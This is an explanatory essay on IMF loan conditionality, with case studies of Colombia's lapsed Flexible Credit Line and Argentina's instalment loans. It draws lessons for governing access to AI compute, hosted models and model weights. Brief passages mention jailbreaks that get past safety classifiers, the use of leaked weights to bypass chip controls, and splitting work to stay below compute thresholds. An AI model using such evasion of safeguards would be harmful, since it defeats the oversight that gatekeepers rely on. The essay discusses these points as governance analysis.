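# Qualification tests and suspension in IMF lending, and what they suggest for access to AI chips and models

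## How IMF loans and AI access are made conditional

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is an organisation of governments that lends foreign currency to members that have run short of it. It attaches conditions to its loans in two ways. It can examine a country before lending and then largely leave it alone, or it can lend in instalments and stop paying when a scheduled check goes badly. Governments and companies now face a similar choice over artificial intelligence (AI). They decide who may buy the chips that train AI models and who may use the strongest models, and they sometimes have to deal with a user who turns out to be a bad risk after getting access. The question is whether either IMF design could govern that access, given that the abilities of AI models change within months and outsiders can't easily see how people use them.

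Conditions on IMF loans have a longer history than conditions on AI access. Nahida (2026), writing for the charity Christian Aid, counts 86 countries that owed the IMF money in October 2025, including 18 of the 26 poorest.

### What the IMF lends for

A country needs foreign currency, mostly dollars, to pay for imports and service its foreign debts. If exports collapse, foreign lenders lose confidence, or the government spends too much, the central bank's reserves fall. The IMF lends to countries with a shortfall in their balance of payments, the record of a country's payments to and from the rest of the world. According to the IMF, the loans let a country rebuild its reserves, stabilize its currency and keep paying for imports while the government corrects the problems that caused the shortfall.

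A loan normally begins with an arrangement. This is a decision by the IMF's Executive Board, which approves its lending, to let a country draw up to a stated amount over a stated period and on stated conditions. The IMF's *Glossary of Selected Financial Terms* has separate entries for the "agreed amount", which is the ceiling, and the "drawn amount", which is what the country has received. The drawn amount can be far below the agreed amount. For example, a country with no present shortage may ask for an arrangement as a precaution and pay a fee to keep the option open. According to *The Stand by Arrangement (SBA)* (2023), an IMF factsheet on its standard short-term loan, the fee starts at 0.15 percent a year of the sum available, and the IMF refunds it if the country draws the money.

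The IMF calls each drawing a purchase, because the borrower buys foreign currency from the IMF with its own currency. The borrower repays by buying its own currency back, which is called a repurchase.

### Tests before lending and checks during it

The IMF's *Operational Guidance Note on Program Design and Conditionality* (2024) sets out the rules. Beyond a small amount that members may use freely, the IMF may not lend without assurance that the money will solve the country's problem, rather than postpone it, and that the country will be able to repay. The note divides this assurance into two parts. The Board approves a request only if it is satisfied with the government's policies and its ability to carry them out, and it approves each later payment only if the government has kept to what it agreed.

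The first part is ex-ante qualification, a test that a borrower must pass before it gets access. The second is ex-post conditionality, in which the lender checks conditions after access has begun and further access depends on the result. An ordinary IMF loan uses both. The Flexible Credit Line, for countries with very strong records, is the purest example of ex-ante qualification. A country that meets its nine criteria can draw the money without later policy conditions, although a two-year line requires a review of qualification after twelve months. An automatic lapse is a rule that ends access on a set date unless a review renews it.

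The IMF pays out most other arrangements in instalments and attaches several kinds of condition to them. A prior action is a step that the government must complete, normally at least five working days before the Board meets to approve a loan, finish a review or excuse a missed target. Staff rely on prior actions mainly where a government has a weak record of doing what it promised. They also warn colleagues that a government may carry one out without real commitment, so that the effect is nominal or soon fades. Tests in general have this weakness, since a borrower who badly wants to pass has a strong reason to look good when tested.

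A quantitative performance criterion is a numerical limit, such as a floor under the central bank's reserves or a ceiling on government borrowing from the central bank. Staff are supposed to use these criteria only for variables that they can monitor objectively and that are important enough that a miss should interrupt payment. When forecasts are too uncertain to support a firm limit, staff set an indicative target instead, and missing it does not by itself stop payment.

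Structural benchmarks cover reforms that are often hard to measure, such as better tax administration or new rules for running state companies. Until 2009, the IMF could make such reforms formal criteria for payment. The Board now treats a missed benchmark as evidence when it next judges the programme as a whole.

The Board makes that judgement at a scheduled review, which determines whether access continues. Reviews normally come every six months, or every three if the risks are acute. The Board assesses whether the government met its conditions and whether the programme can still work, and it can reset the conditions for the next period. On 28 September 2026, for example, it completed the fourth review of a 40-month loan to Liberia and the first review of a separate 21-month one (IMF, 2026).

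If a borrower misses a performance criterion, the Board can grant a waiver, which lets access continue, if it believes that the programme will succeed anyway. The miss should be minor or temporary, or the government should already have taken corrective action. Staff may also treat a miss as minor because they have concluded that the target was a mistake, which leaves a good deal of room for judgement. Argentina has needed several waivers since 2018.

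Suspension means stopping access that somebody already has, temporarily or permanently. An instalment loan is easy to suspend because each instalment is paid only if somebody decides to release it. If IMF staff think a programme has gone off track, they can decline to propose that the Board complete the review, and the next instalment is not paid.

All of this depends on figures that the borrower supplies. A borrower misreports when it gives the lender false or incomplete figures and the lender bases a payment on them. To guard against this, IMF staff routinely examine the central bank's audits and controls, usually before the Board approves the loan and at the latest by the first review. Staff may also examine the government's budget accounts, but only when the loan finances the budget directly.

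The IMF's 2018 review of its lending judged three-quarters of programmes between September 2011 and the end of 2017 successful or partially successful. This was the IMF's assessment of its own lending, and many of those programmes may have been only partially successful. The review also found that growth forecasts were often too optimistic, which makes targets based on them wrong from the start. The Board concluded a further review, covering programmes from 2018 to 2024, on 14 September 2026. According to Channel Africa's *IMF moves to make lending programmes more realistic, adaptable*, future programmes will make more use of contingency plans and will regularly compare results with the original targets.

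### An invented loan

Suppose a country, Marovia, wants to borrow $6 billion over two years. If the IMF uses only a qualification test, it examines Marovia's accounts, approves them, and lets the government draw the whole sum whenever it chooses. If the IMF lends in instalments, Marovia gets $1.2 billion on approval and another $1.2 billion after each of four reviews, at months 6, 12, 18 and 24, as long as its reserves stay above $10 billion.

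Marovia passes the test and the first review. In month 7 a new government takes office and starts spending the reserves to support the currency. In month 8 it requests all the money available to it. If the test is the only condition, Marovia receives $6 billion and the IMF has nothing left to withhold. If the loan is paid in instalments, Marovia has received $2.4 billion by then and can draw no more before month 12. In month 12 the reserves are $8.5 billion, which is below the floor, so the Board can either grant a waiver or withhold the remaining $3.6 billion.

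The qualification test works better than instalments if Marovia keeps its sensible government but the price of its main export halves in month 3 and it needs $4 billion within weeks. The test would have let it have the money at once. Under the instalment plan, it has only $1.2 billion and must ask the Board to rearrange the schedule during a crisis. The protection that instalments give against dishonest borrowers can therefore delay money that honest borrowers urgently need.

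In the first story, a cut-off would not recover the $2.4 billion that Marovia has already received. Marovia still owes it, and the IMF will not lend again while a repayment is overdue. A cut-off stops only the money not yet paid out, and how much that is depends on how the lender divided the loan at the start.

### What an AI gatekeeper can grant

Access to AI comes in three main forms, and they differ in how much the gatekeeper still holds after saying yes.

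Training compute is the chips and processing time used to build an AI model. A frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the best capability of the day, needs thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that this makes compute the easiest ingredient of AI to regulate. Outsiders can detect and count it, a seller can refuse to supply it, and a handful of companies control key steps in making it. Data, algorithms and finished models are much easier to copy. A gatekeeper can supply compute by shipping chips or by renting out time on chips that stay where they are. A gatekeeper that rents out chips can end the rental, but one whose chips have already reached a foreign data centre can do little beyond refusing the next shipment.

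Hosted access means using a model over the internet while it stays on computers that its developer or a cloud company (the host) controls. Because every request passes through those computers, the host can screen it, often with a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests or answers. When users find a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards, the host can repair the classifier or close the account.

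The third form is a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* describes a model as in essence a file. Anyone with a copy can run it, using far less computing power than training required. Recipients of the weights therefore benefit from all the computing power used in training, and Sastry and colleagues note that a person with moderate technical skill could use the weights to bypass chip controls altogether.

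Staged access means opening a model or a supply of chips to successive groups, each on its own conditions. A developer might give access to a few vetted security firms first and to the general public months later.

Governments, chip sellers, cloud companies and model developers all control access to AI. Governments license chip exports. Chip sellers, above all Nvidia, choose their customers within those rules, and cloud companies rent out computing time and host other companies' models. Developers set their own terms for who may use their models. OpenAI, for example, refuses service by default outside a published list of supported countries, as the blogger okhodjaev describes. These parties also come into conflict with one another. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disagreed with the US Department of Defense over the use of frontier models for domestic surveillance and autonomous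 weapons. US officials then designated the company a "supply chain risk", and it sued. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the British defence think tank RUSI, presents the dispute as one of a growing number of US government attempts to reclaim control of frontier AI.

Developers apply for compute, and customers apply for hosted models or weights. A frontier developer both applies for access and grants it, since it asks a cloud company or a government for chips and then decides who may use the models it trains on them.

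### Matching the two fields

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between IMF conditionality and access to AI, so the correspondences below are original and no one has yet criticized them. The closest published analogies are to carbon permits and uranium. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes tradable compute permits that cost safer developers less. Sastry and colleagues use the tracking of uranium from mine to enrichment plant as a model for tracking chips.

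| IMF lending | Training compute | Hosted access | Copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender: the IMF | Government, chip seller or cloud company | Developer or cloud host, sometimes under government orders | Developer that shares the file |
| Borrower: a member government | Developer or data-centre owner | Customer | Anyone who receives a copy |
| Instalment: a purchase after a review | Next shipment of chips or next block of rented time | Each further period of service | None, as the whole file arrives at once |
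| Review: usually every six months | Check on where the chips are and who uses them | Check on the customer and its requests | Possible, but only the next version is left to withhold |
| Suspension: the next purchase does not happen | Shipments stop or the rental ends | The host closes the account | No effect on copies already out |

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the uranium analogy fails at the last column. Knowing how a bomb works has rarely been enough to build one, because the material is so hard to make, whereas an AI model file is already the finished product.

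The IMF comparison also fits poorly in the same column, and on repayment. A borrower that loses access to IMF funds must still repay what it drew, on a schedule. A customer that loses access to a hosted model returns nothing and keeps the answers it has already received, and returning a set of weights would not reduce the provider's exposure.

Measurement may turn out to be the harder problem. Central bank reserves can be counted in dollars, so a minimum level of reserves is a workable performance criterion, at least if the central bank is honest. Compute is almost as easy to measure, since cloud companies already meter and bill it by the hour. But a gatekeeper cares about what a model can do and what its user does with it, and compute is only a stand-in for these. Christoph concedes that compute is not itself harm, and that developers might split up their work to stay below a threshold.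 Sastry and colleagues add that better algorithms and chips steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so they want regulators to revisit any such limits at least once a year.

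## The Flexible Credit Line: Colombia qualifies and then loses access

The idea of testing countries before they need money came out of the Asian financial crisis. In 1997 and 1998 investors pulled out of Thailand, then its neighbours, and later Russia and Brazil, even though some of these countries had sensible policies. In April 1999 the IMF created the Contingent Credit Line, which let a country with good policies sign up in calm times and draw money if a crisis elsewhere spread to it.

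No country ever signed up for the IMF's Contingent Credit Line. The IMF softened the terms in 2000 and let the line expire in November 2003. A country that had passed the test still couldn't count on the money, because the Board would hold a second review before releasing most of it. Governments also worried that asking for the line might suggest to investors that they expected a crisis. Losing it later would be worse, because investors would conclude that the IMF thought the country's position had worsened.

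In March 2000, a commission appointed by the US Congress and chaired by the economist Allan Meltzer proposed that the IMF stop bargaining with governments over policy and lend only to countries that already met a few published standards. Countries would have to open their markets to foreign banks, make sure that banks held enough capital, publish when their debts fell due, and keep their budgets within limits set by the IMF. A country that met the standards could borrow at once, for a few months, at a penalty rate of interest. Most of the commission's members thought that conditions negotiated during a crisis came too late and that governments often ignored them afterwards. The US Treasury objected that many countries would fail the standards and that the IMF would then have no way to help them.

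The IMF didn't adopt the plan. It kept instalment lending for most members and continued to look for an advance test that its strongest members would use. A short-term facility created in October 2008 attracted no borrowers either. In March 2009, at the height of the global financial crisis, the IMF replaced it with the Flexible Credit Line, which lets a country that qualifies draw without a second review.

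### From a private request to an open line

According to the IMF's staff guidance note, *Flexible Credit Line and Short-Term Liquidity Line* (2025), a government begins by telling IMF staff or management, in confidence, that it is interested. Staff urge governments to keep their interest private because news of a failed application could frighten investors, and they normally decline to comment if the request leaks.

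Staff then assess the country, often without a special visit, because they already have most of the figures from the Article IV consultation, the IMF's review of nearly every member, usually held once a year. If staff and the IMF's management conclude that the country does not qualify, the process ends and nobody tells the Executive Board that the country applied.

If management thinks the country may qualify, it consults the Board at an informal meeting. Directors receive a short note about a week before the meeting. The government then writes a letter about its plans, and staff write a full report, which directors normally have two weeks to read before they vote. The IMF expects the government to let it publish the report, because much of the line's value comes from investors knowing that the country qualified.

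As soon as the IMF approves a line, the country may draw all of it, at once or in parts. The IMF sets no upper limit on the size of a line, asks for no prior actions and attaches no targets. To draw, the government only has to declare a balance of payments need. It repays each drawing between three and a quarter and five years later.

Most governments treat the line as insurance and hope never to draw on it. On the fee schedule in the IMF's *The Flexible Credit Line (FCL)*, a factsheet, a line the size of Colombia's most recent one would cost about SDR 12 million a year, or $16 million. (The SDR, or special drawing right, is the IMF's unit of account. It was worth about $1.32 in April 2024.)

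A one-year line stays open for the whole year. On a two-year line, access stops automatically after twelve months until the Board completes its review, the only scheduled check.

Because the IMF sets no later conditions, staff look for other reassurance. If an election is near, they ask the candidates to promise to keep the country's policies strong. Since 2023 staff have also had to brief the Board after any big policy change, such as one made by a new government. The briefing can influence the country's next request, but the country can keep drawing on the credit line in the meantime.

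### Nine criteria, with room for judgement

Staff assess each country against nine criteria. Each criterion has a core indicator, often a number, that shows roughly how high the standard is. The third indicator refers to a country's quota, its share in the IMF's capital.

| Criterion | Core indicator |
|---|---|
| Sustainable external position | The IMF's latest assessment does not rate it "weaker" or "substantially weaker" than the economy warrants |
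| Mostly private capital flows | Public flows make up less than half, on a three-year average |
| Steady government access to capital markets | Foreign borrowing in at least three of the last five years, totalling at least 50 percent of quota, and no loss of access in the past year |
| Comfortable reserves (if the line is a precaution) | A three-year average above 100 percent of the IMF's adequacy yardstick, with no year below 80 percent |
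| Sound public finances | Public debt is sustainable "with a high probability" |
| Low and stable inflation | Average inflation below 10 percent in each of the past five years |
| Sound financial system | Banks' average capital is above the regulatory minimum, and the latest consultation found no significant solvency risk |
| Effective financial supervision | No substantial concerns in the IMF's latest report |
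| Trustworthy public data | The country subscribes to the IMF's data standard or is making satisfactory progress towards it |

A country can miss one of these and still qualify. The guidance describes the assessment as "not a tick-the-box exercise". A significant shortcoming normally rules a country out, but staff may decide that something else makes up for it. According to the IMF's *Review of the Flexible Credit Line, the Short-Term Liquidity Line* (2023), Chile got its lines with reserves below 100 percent of the yardstick. Staff accepted this because Chile's government held other foreign assets it could sell quickly, the country had foreign-currency credit lines, and its exchange rate could move to absorb shocks.

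Colombia is a more striking exception. Its consumer prices rose by an average of 11.7 percent in 2023, well over the limit for inflation, but the Board still approved a new line for it in April 2024. The decision was defensible because inflation had jumped in most countries after the pandemic, and Colombia's central bank was keeping interest rates high to bring it down. But it also means that governments and investors cannot work out from the published thresholds which countries will qualify.

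### Colombia, from "very strong" to cancelled

Colombia was one of the first countries to take a Flexible Credit Line, in 2009, and it renewed the line repeatedly. In 2020, during the pandemic, it became the first country to draw on one, borrowing SDR 3.75 billion, or $5.4 billion (GlobalSource Partners, *The IMF says “hmmmm”*). That was less than a third of the line, which had grown to $17.2 billion (PNI, *IMF board approves two-year $9.8 bn credit line for Colombia*). IMF staff later studied investors' reaction to the drawing and found no significant change in Colombia's borrowing costs.

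After that, Colombia planned to gradually stop using the line. The IMF (2022) approved a smaller line of $9.8 billion in April 2022. The Board completed the twelve-month review on 26 April 2023, three days before the anniversary of the approval, and confirmed that Colombia still qualified, according to *The IMF’s Executive Board concludes Review of Colombia's Performance* (2023) from Banco de la República, the country's central bank.

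At its consultation with Colombia in early 2024, the IMF Board still commended the country's "very strong macroeconomic policies". On 26 April 2024 the IMF approved another two-year credit line of SDR 6.1335 billion (about $8.1 billion), exactly three times Colombia's quota (IMF, 2024).

The government's budget was already worsening, according to the IMF's *Colombia 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025). Tax revenue in 2024 fell short of the budget forecast by nearly 4 percent of GDP, partly because coal prices had dropped and companies had overpaid their taxes the year before. The government cut spending late in the year, mostly on already low investment, and put off paying bills worth another 3 percent of GDP. The central government's deficit grew from 4.2 percent of GDP in 2023 to 6.7 percent in 2024, and public debt passed 61 percent.

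An IMF team visited Bogotá from 3 to 17 February 2025, when the government was aiming for a 2025 deficit of 5.1 percent. Many people doubted it would meet that target. José Ignacio López, head of the Colombian think tank ANIF, told Finance Colombia (2025) that these doubts were delaying the annual consultation, and analysts at GlobalSource Partners gave the same explanation. The Flexible Credit Line review had to wait for the consultation because a country can qualify only if its consultation was very positive.

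The twelve months ran out on 26 April 2025, and Colombia could no longer draw. In a short statement that day, the IMF's communications director, Julie Kozack, said that Colombia's continued qualification depended on completing the consultation and then the review (IMF, 2025). She did not say that Colombia had failed anything.

Aranguren Hernández (2025), in *IMF suspends Colombia's flexible credit line amid fiscal concerns*, reported that Colombian bonds fell sharply after the suspension. It is hard to tell how much harm the suspension itself did, since Colombia's borrowing costs had been rising since mid-2024 and rating agencies had been downgrading it. The country could still borrow abroad. It sold $3.8 billion of dollar bonds that April, though at a margin over US government debt almost a percentage point wider than in October 2024, and €4.1 billion of euro bonds in September.

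The sceptics were right about the budget. In June the government forecast a deficit of 7.1 percent for 2025 and suspended its fiscal rule, which limits deficits, until the end of 2027. On 29 September the IMF's directors finally concluded the consultation, saying that Colombia's fiscal policy and framework had "weakened considerably" from the "very strong" rating the line requires. Two days later Colombia cancelled the line with almost seven months left to run, and the IMF (2025) announced that it would refund commitment fees.

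Colombia stopped qualifying in 2025 because of a judgement about its government's budget policy, although it still met most of the numerical thresholds. Its reserves stood at 131 percent of the yardstick in June 2025, its banks were well capitalised, and IMF staff thought its external position was broadly in line with fundamentals. Its weak spot was the debt criterion, since the directors considered the debt sustainable only if the government carried out its planned cuts. Colombia had qualified in 2024 despite missing a threshold.

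Colombia had drawn none of the $8.1 billion, so the lapse cut off its access to all of it. Colombia kept repaying the money it had borrowed in 2020 on schedule, with the last payment due in December 2025, according to Banco de la República's *Cancellation of the Flexible Credit Line with the International Monetary Fund* (2025).

### Why the IMF did not have to decide

Colombia's access lapsed in April 2025 because the IMF's Board had not completed a review by a date known a year in advance. Banco de la República and much of the press called this a suspension by the IMF, but strictly it happened without anyone having to act. Keeping the line open would have required staff to write a favourable report and the directors to approve it.

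If the rule had let Colombia keep the line for two years unless the Board voted to stop it, somebody would have had to propose that vote in the spring of 2025, against an elected government that was still forecasting a deficit of 5.1 percent. The Board would have had to declare a member unfit on the basis of a disputed forecast. The directors did not settle on a published view until 29 September, and Colombia could have drawn $8.1 billion on any day until then. Under the actual rule, access lapsed five months earlier, while the evidence was incomplete, and the borrower bore the consequences of the uncertainty.

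Losing access because of a late review is hard on a borrower that did not cause the delay. The IMF limits this risk by scheduling the review in the last two weeks before the anniversary. The Board can also restore access by completing the review late. If it had done so in July 2025, for example, Colombia could have drawn again until April 2026.

The IMF's team already knew that the 2024 deficit had overshot when it left Bogotá on 17 February, but Colombia could still have drawn the full sum for another 68 days, until the line closed. A government that expects to fail its review has a reason to draw just before access lapses, when the IMF can do least about it, and some would. Colombia didn't, and with reserves of more than $60 billion it would have had trouble justifying a need for the money.

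A gatekeeper for AI could copy the lapse rule more easily than the nine criteria. A government that licenses chip exports, or a developer that admits customers to a restricted model, will often suspect a customer without having proof. If access ends on a set date, the gatekeeper can act on suspicion alone by declining to renew. The rule would be harder to apply to a large number of customers. The IMF has about 190 members, reviews most of them every year, and has only a few of these lines open at any time. A cloud company with a hundred thousand customers would be tempted to renew them all automatically, which would make the rule useless.

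### Mexico's smaller line

A review can also reduce a country's credit line. Mexico has held a Flexible Credit Line since 2009 and renewed it in November 2025 at about $24 billion, or 200 percent of its quota. Reuters reported in El Economista's *México anuncia reducción de la línea de crédito flexible con el FMI* (2026) that the mid-term review of 12 November 2026 reduced the line to 150 percent of quota, about $18 billion, for the remaining year.

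The commission of finance ministry and central bank officials that announced Mexico's cut called it voluntary and said the IMF had confirmed that Mexico still met every criterion. The IMF does press countries with large credit lines to shrink them. A government that asks for more than 200 percent of its quota as a precaution must explain how it will eventually do without the line. Mexico was at that limit, not above it, so the rule did not require a cut.

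Under the guidance, a line changes size during its term only when the country asks and the Board agrees, so the IMF has no formal way to reduce a line slightly when it has minor doubts about a country. It can complete the review and leave the line unchanged, or leave the review unfinished, in which case the country loses access to the whole line. Staff may privately suggest that the country request a smaller line, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. It would make sense for gatekeepers that can ration what they provide, such as suppliers of computing time, to write partial reductions into their rules.

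### Why so few countries have asked

By October 2023, more than fourteen years after the IMF created the Flexible Credit Line, six countries had used it: Mexico, Colombia, Poland, Chile, Peru and Morocco. Poland had left by choice in 2017, and Peru would do the same in 2024. When Birdsall, Rojas-Suarez and Diofasi wrote *Expanding Global Liquidity Insurance*, they counted four users of the line and its sister instrument, the Precautionary and Liquidity Line, combined. They found it puzzling that so few countries wanted either one, since the sums were very large and the IMF attached few or no conditions.

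Cost doesn't explain it. In the 2023 review, IMF staff estimated that a line of 450 percent of quota cost about 0.26 percent a year in fees, compared with about 2.2 percent for borrowing the same sum and holding it as reserves.

The tests exclude many countries. For the review, IMF staff tried a rough screen that required public debt below 70 percent of GDP, adequate reserves, inflation under 10 percent and moderate foreign financing needs. Only about a fifth of Europe's emerging economies passed. Many countries that would pass see no need for the IMF because they have large reserves, swap lines (standing agreements under which central banks lend each other currency) or a regional fund. This may be why the line caught on mainly in Latin America, where such alternatives are smaller. Of the five countries with open lines in 2023, all but Morocco were Latin American.

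Stigma, the fear that any dealing with the IMF makes a country look weak, is the traditional explanation. When IMF staff surveyed governments for the review, respondents did not name it as the main reason. The staff admitted that current and past users were overrepresented among those who answered. A government that stays away from the IMF because of stigma has little reason to fill in its questionnaire, so the survey can hardly rule stigma out.

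Governments also fear losing the line in public, a fear that had already hurt the Contingent Credit Line. The IMF keeps failed applications secret, but it can't hide a failed renewal, because investors know the renewal date. Staff therefore warn a government early if its renewal is in doubt, so that it can change its policies or prepare to leave quietly. Colombia's case probably didn't reassure other governments, because its bonds fell after a bland statement about unfinished paperwork. But Colombia kept borrowing abroad, though on worse terms, and suffered no run on its currency, so losing the line may do less harm than governments fear. Its experience can't settle the question, since it is only one case and the country had a budget crisis at the same time.

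### Did the test pick the right countries?

IMF staff looked at how users had scored when they qualified. The typical user had reserves of 139 percent of the yardstick, against the required 100, and private money made up 76 percent of its capital flows, against the required 50. Staff concluded that they had applied the criteria properly, though they were reviewing their own work.

*The IMF and precautionary lending* (Essers and Ide, 2019) uses data on Mexico, Colombia and Poland, then the only users, to estimate which characteristics made a country more likely to have a credit line. How much a country stood to gain from insurance and how acceptable it was to the IMF both mattered. This is what we would expect if the qualification test worked, although three countries are a small sample.

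Investors seem to have trusted the test as well. Giulio Lisi, an IMF economist, compared countries that had just announced a new line of either type with similar countries that had not. In the first seven trading days, the margin that countries with a new line paid over US government debt fell by between 0.17 and 0.24 percentage points more, and after another 30 trading days the gap was over 0.7 points. But most of these countries had applied when their borrowing costs were unusually high, and such costs tend to fall anyway, so the true effect is probably smaller.

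No user of the Flexible Credit Line has defaulted on the IMF, but this is weak evidence that the qualification test works, since only Colombia had drawn on a line by 2023. Colombia's rating fell from "very strong" to inadequate in seventeen months, which is better evidence of how reliable the test is. The Board may have misjudged the country in April 2024, or the government may have changed course afterwards. The directors took the second view, saying that the deterioration began after Colombia's request. Either way, the test could not predict a year ahead, and an AI model's abilities change much faster than the budget of a middle-sized country.

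### A test with light reviews attached

Countries that would narrowly fail to qualify for the Flexible Credit Line can apply for the Precautionary and Liquidity Line, which the IMF created in 2011 for economies that are sound but not very strong. Staff group the nine criteria into five areas: the external position, the budget, monetary policy, the banks, and data. A country should do well in at least three and must not do badly in any. It then gets part of the money on approval and the rest after a year, and the Board normally reviews its progress every six months. In 2023 the IMF raised the cap on total lending under the line from 500 to 600 percent of quota.

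The conditions focus on the weaknesses found in the test. Panama and Jamaica both did well enough overall in the IMF staff's assessment but fell short on data and on supervising banks to prevent money laundering. The conditions for Jamaica's line, which the Board approved in 2023, therefore included a national committee to plan better statistics. Panama's line had a similar emphasis. By the time it expired in January 2023, the government had made substantial progress on data but had not joined the IMF's data standard.

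Morocco has gone furthest with the IMF's Precautionary and Liquidity Line, holding four in a row from 2012. It cut its budget deficit by about 2.5 percent of GDP by 2019 and drew the full SDR 2.15 billion available when the pandemic struck. In 2023 it moved up to a Flexible Credit Line, which has no conditions after approval. The IMF had by then monitored Morocco under light conditions for eight years, and the prospect of a better line gave Morocco a reason to cooperate. The Precautionary and Liquidity Line has had even fewer users than the Flexible Credit Line, and in 2023 only Jamaica and North Macedonia had one.

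## Loans paid in instalments: Argentina since 2018

Most countries that need to borrow from the IMF couldn't pass the test for either credit line, so the IMF lends to them in instalments and decides at each review whether to continue. Argentina is the largest trial of this method. It has had three instalment loans since 2018, and by April 2026 it owed the IMF more than $57 billion, or 34.5 percent of the IMF's outstanding loans, according to MercoPress (2026).

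### How a review runs

The second review of Argentina's current loan ended nearly five months after the test date, 31 December 2025, by which the government had to meet its targets. IMF staff visited Buenos Aires in early February to check the figures and negotiate the next targets, and the talks then dragged on, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *IMF reaches agreement with Argentina on loan programme review* (2026). On 15 April the IMF (2026) announced a staff-level agreement, meaning that staff would recommend the review to the Board, whose directors could still reject it. Staff finished their report on 8 May, accompanied by a letter from the government setting out its commitments up to the end of 2026. The Board voted on 21 May and released about $1 billion.

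The Board can complete a review or complete it with a waiver, or the review can stall because staff don't bring it to a vote. If it stalls, access stops by default, as Colombia's did, but by then the borrower has normally spent the earlier instalments.

Argentina has been through all three outcomes.

| Loan | Approved | Paid | Reviews completed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | $50 billion, later $57 billion | About $45 billion | 4 of 12 | Stalled in August 2019, cancelled in July 2020 |
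| March 2022 | About $44 billion | About $41 billion | 8 of 10 | Expired at the end of 2024 |
| April 2025 | About $20 billion | $15.8 billion by May 2026 | 2, with the third before the Board | Runs until April 2029 |

### The largest loan in the IMF's history

In the spring of 2018 investors rushed to sell Argentine assets, the peso fell, and President Mauricio Macri's government asked the IMF for help. On 20 June the Board approved $50 billion, the largest loan in the IMF's history apart from Flexible Credit Lines. Argentina drew $15 billion at once. The other $35 billion would become available in twelve equal instalments, one after each quarterly review, and the government said it would treat this money as a precaution.

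The IMF staff's *Ex-Post Evaluation of Exceptional Access Under the 2018 Stand-By Arrangement* (2021) examined what went wrong. Argentina had already had 21 IMF arrangements, and only a few had paid out in full. Many Argentines blamed the IMF for earlier crises, so the IMF wanted this programme to look like the government's own. It asked for no prior actions and attached less than a third as many structural conditions as it had to its other loans of exceptional size. It also accepted the government's forecast that the economy would grow by 0.4 percent in 2018 and then recover quickly. The economy shrank by 2.6 percent that year and by 2.1 percent the next.

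The government also ruled out postponing payments on its debt and restoring controls on money leaving the country, two measures that the evaluators thought could have made the programme sturdier. IMF staff rated the debt "sustainable but not with high probability". The government held up publication of the staff report for a month because it disliked the phrase.

By the first review, in October 2018, the peso had fallen sharply, Argentina had missed its monetary targets, and its central bank had sold more dollars than the programme allowed. The Board granted waivers and raised the loan to $57 billion. It also brought payments forward, and the government used the money to finance its budget. In return, the government promised to balance its budget excluding interest payments in 2019, a year earlier than planned.

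Bringing payments forward greatly reduced how much money a later suspension could withhold. Argentina had received about $45 billion by the end of the fourth review, compared with the roughly $27 billion it could have received on the original schedule.

### The halt of August 2019

Argentina met its numerical criteria in the next three reviews, and the Board completed the fourth review on 12 July 2019. But inflation was heading for 54 percent a year, three times the rate in the original programme, and the government could borrow only for shorter and shorter periods. The criteria measured things the government could control, such as the budget balance before interest. They could not measure what worried investors more, which was whether Argentina would still pay its debts after the October election.

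When polls began to suggest that the election would bring a change of government, IMF staff consulted two opposition candidates in private. Both publicly criticised parts of the programme and indicated that they would renegotiate it.

In August the opposition candidate, Alberto Fernández, beat Macri in primary elections by a surprisingly large margin. The peso and the stock market plunged, and the finance minister resigned. Within weeks the government announced that it would postpone some debt payments and imposed controls on foreign currency, two steps it had refused to consider in 2018. IMF staff abandoned the fifth review, planned for September. The new government cancelled the loan on 24 July 2020.

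Soon after approving the loan, the IMF began working privately on a "Plan B", including thresholds at which Argentina would need to find other money or postpone its debt payments. Staff and the government didn't agree on what to do if Argentina reached them until the fourth review, a month before the collapse. The IMF's risk management office took no part in the reviews, and nobody consulted it while the programme was running.

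The halt kept back about $12 billion. By then the IMF had paid out almost four-fifths of the loan.

### A second loan to repay the first

Argentina couldn't repay the $45 billion on schedule because most of it fell due in 2022 and 2023. In March 2022 the Board approved a new loan of about $44 billion over 30 months, most of which went towards repaying the old one. The IMF's *Argentina* (2025) evaluation traced this loan's difficult circumstances to the failure of the 2018 programme and the large repayments due to the IMF.

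The IMF had little to gain by suspending its lending to Argentina, because if it had refused an instalment, Argentina would probably have missed a payment to it soon afterwards.

At the second review, in October 2022, the government asked for two kinds of waiver, according to an IMF list of Argentina's programmes. One was for criteria it had missed. The other, a waiver of applicability, lets the Board pay without knowing whether the borrower met the target when the test date has passed but the figures aren't ready. A reviewer of an AI developer could face the same choice if the developer asked for more computing time to train its next model before tests of the last one were finished.

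In August 2023, after a severe drought had cut exports, the Board combined the fifth and sixth reviews, excused the missed targets and released about $7.5 billion, two months before a presidential election. Argentina had received about $41 billion by June 2024. The last two reviews never took place, and the loan expired with only about $3 billion not paid out.

### The current programme

The Board approved a third loan, of about $20 billion over 48 months, on 11 April 2025. By then, President Javier Milei had turned a budget deficit into a surplus and cut inflation steeply. Argentina immediately received $12 billion, or 60 percent of the loan.

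The main target is for net international reserves, roughly the central bank's foreign currency minus what it owes to others. Argentina missed it at the first test, in mid-June 2025. The IMF Board still completed the review on 31 July, saying that the government had met the other key criteria and taken corrective measures (IMF 2025). The government had asked for a waiver and for changes to later targets and the payment schedule (IMF, *Argentina*, 2025).

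At the second test, on 31 December 2025, reserves were about $10 billion below the floor, according to the IMF's *Staff Report for the 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026). Argentines had bought huge amounts of dollars before the October midterm elections, and the central bank and treasury had sold reserves to support the peso. The US Treasury helped with a $20 billion swap agreement. The Board granted another waiver in May 2026 and lowered the target for the end of June to allow for the shortfall, so missing one test made the next one easier. The Board had some reason to be lenient, since Argentina had met its budget target and the central bank had been buying dollars daily since January.

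In the same report, staff wrote that Argentina's ability to repay the IMF was subject to "exceptional risks". They expected payments due to the IMF to reach 18 percent of the central bank's gross reserves in 2027. They still rated the public debt as sustainable but not with high probability, the same rating as in 2018. A country with that rating would not meet the debt standard for a Flexible Credit Line.

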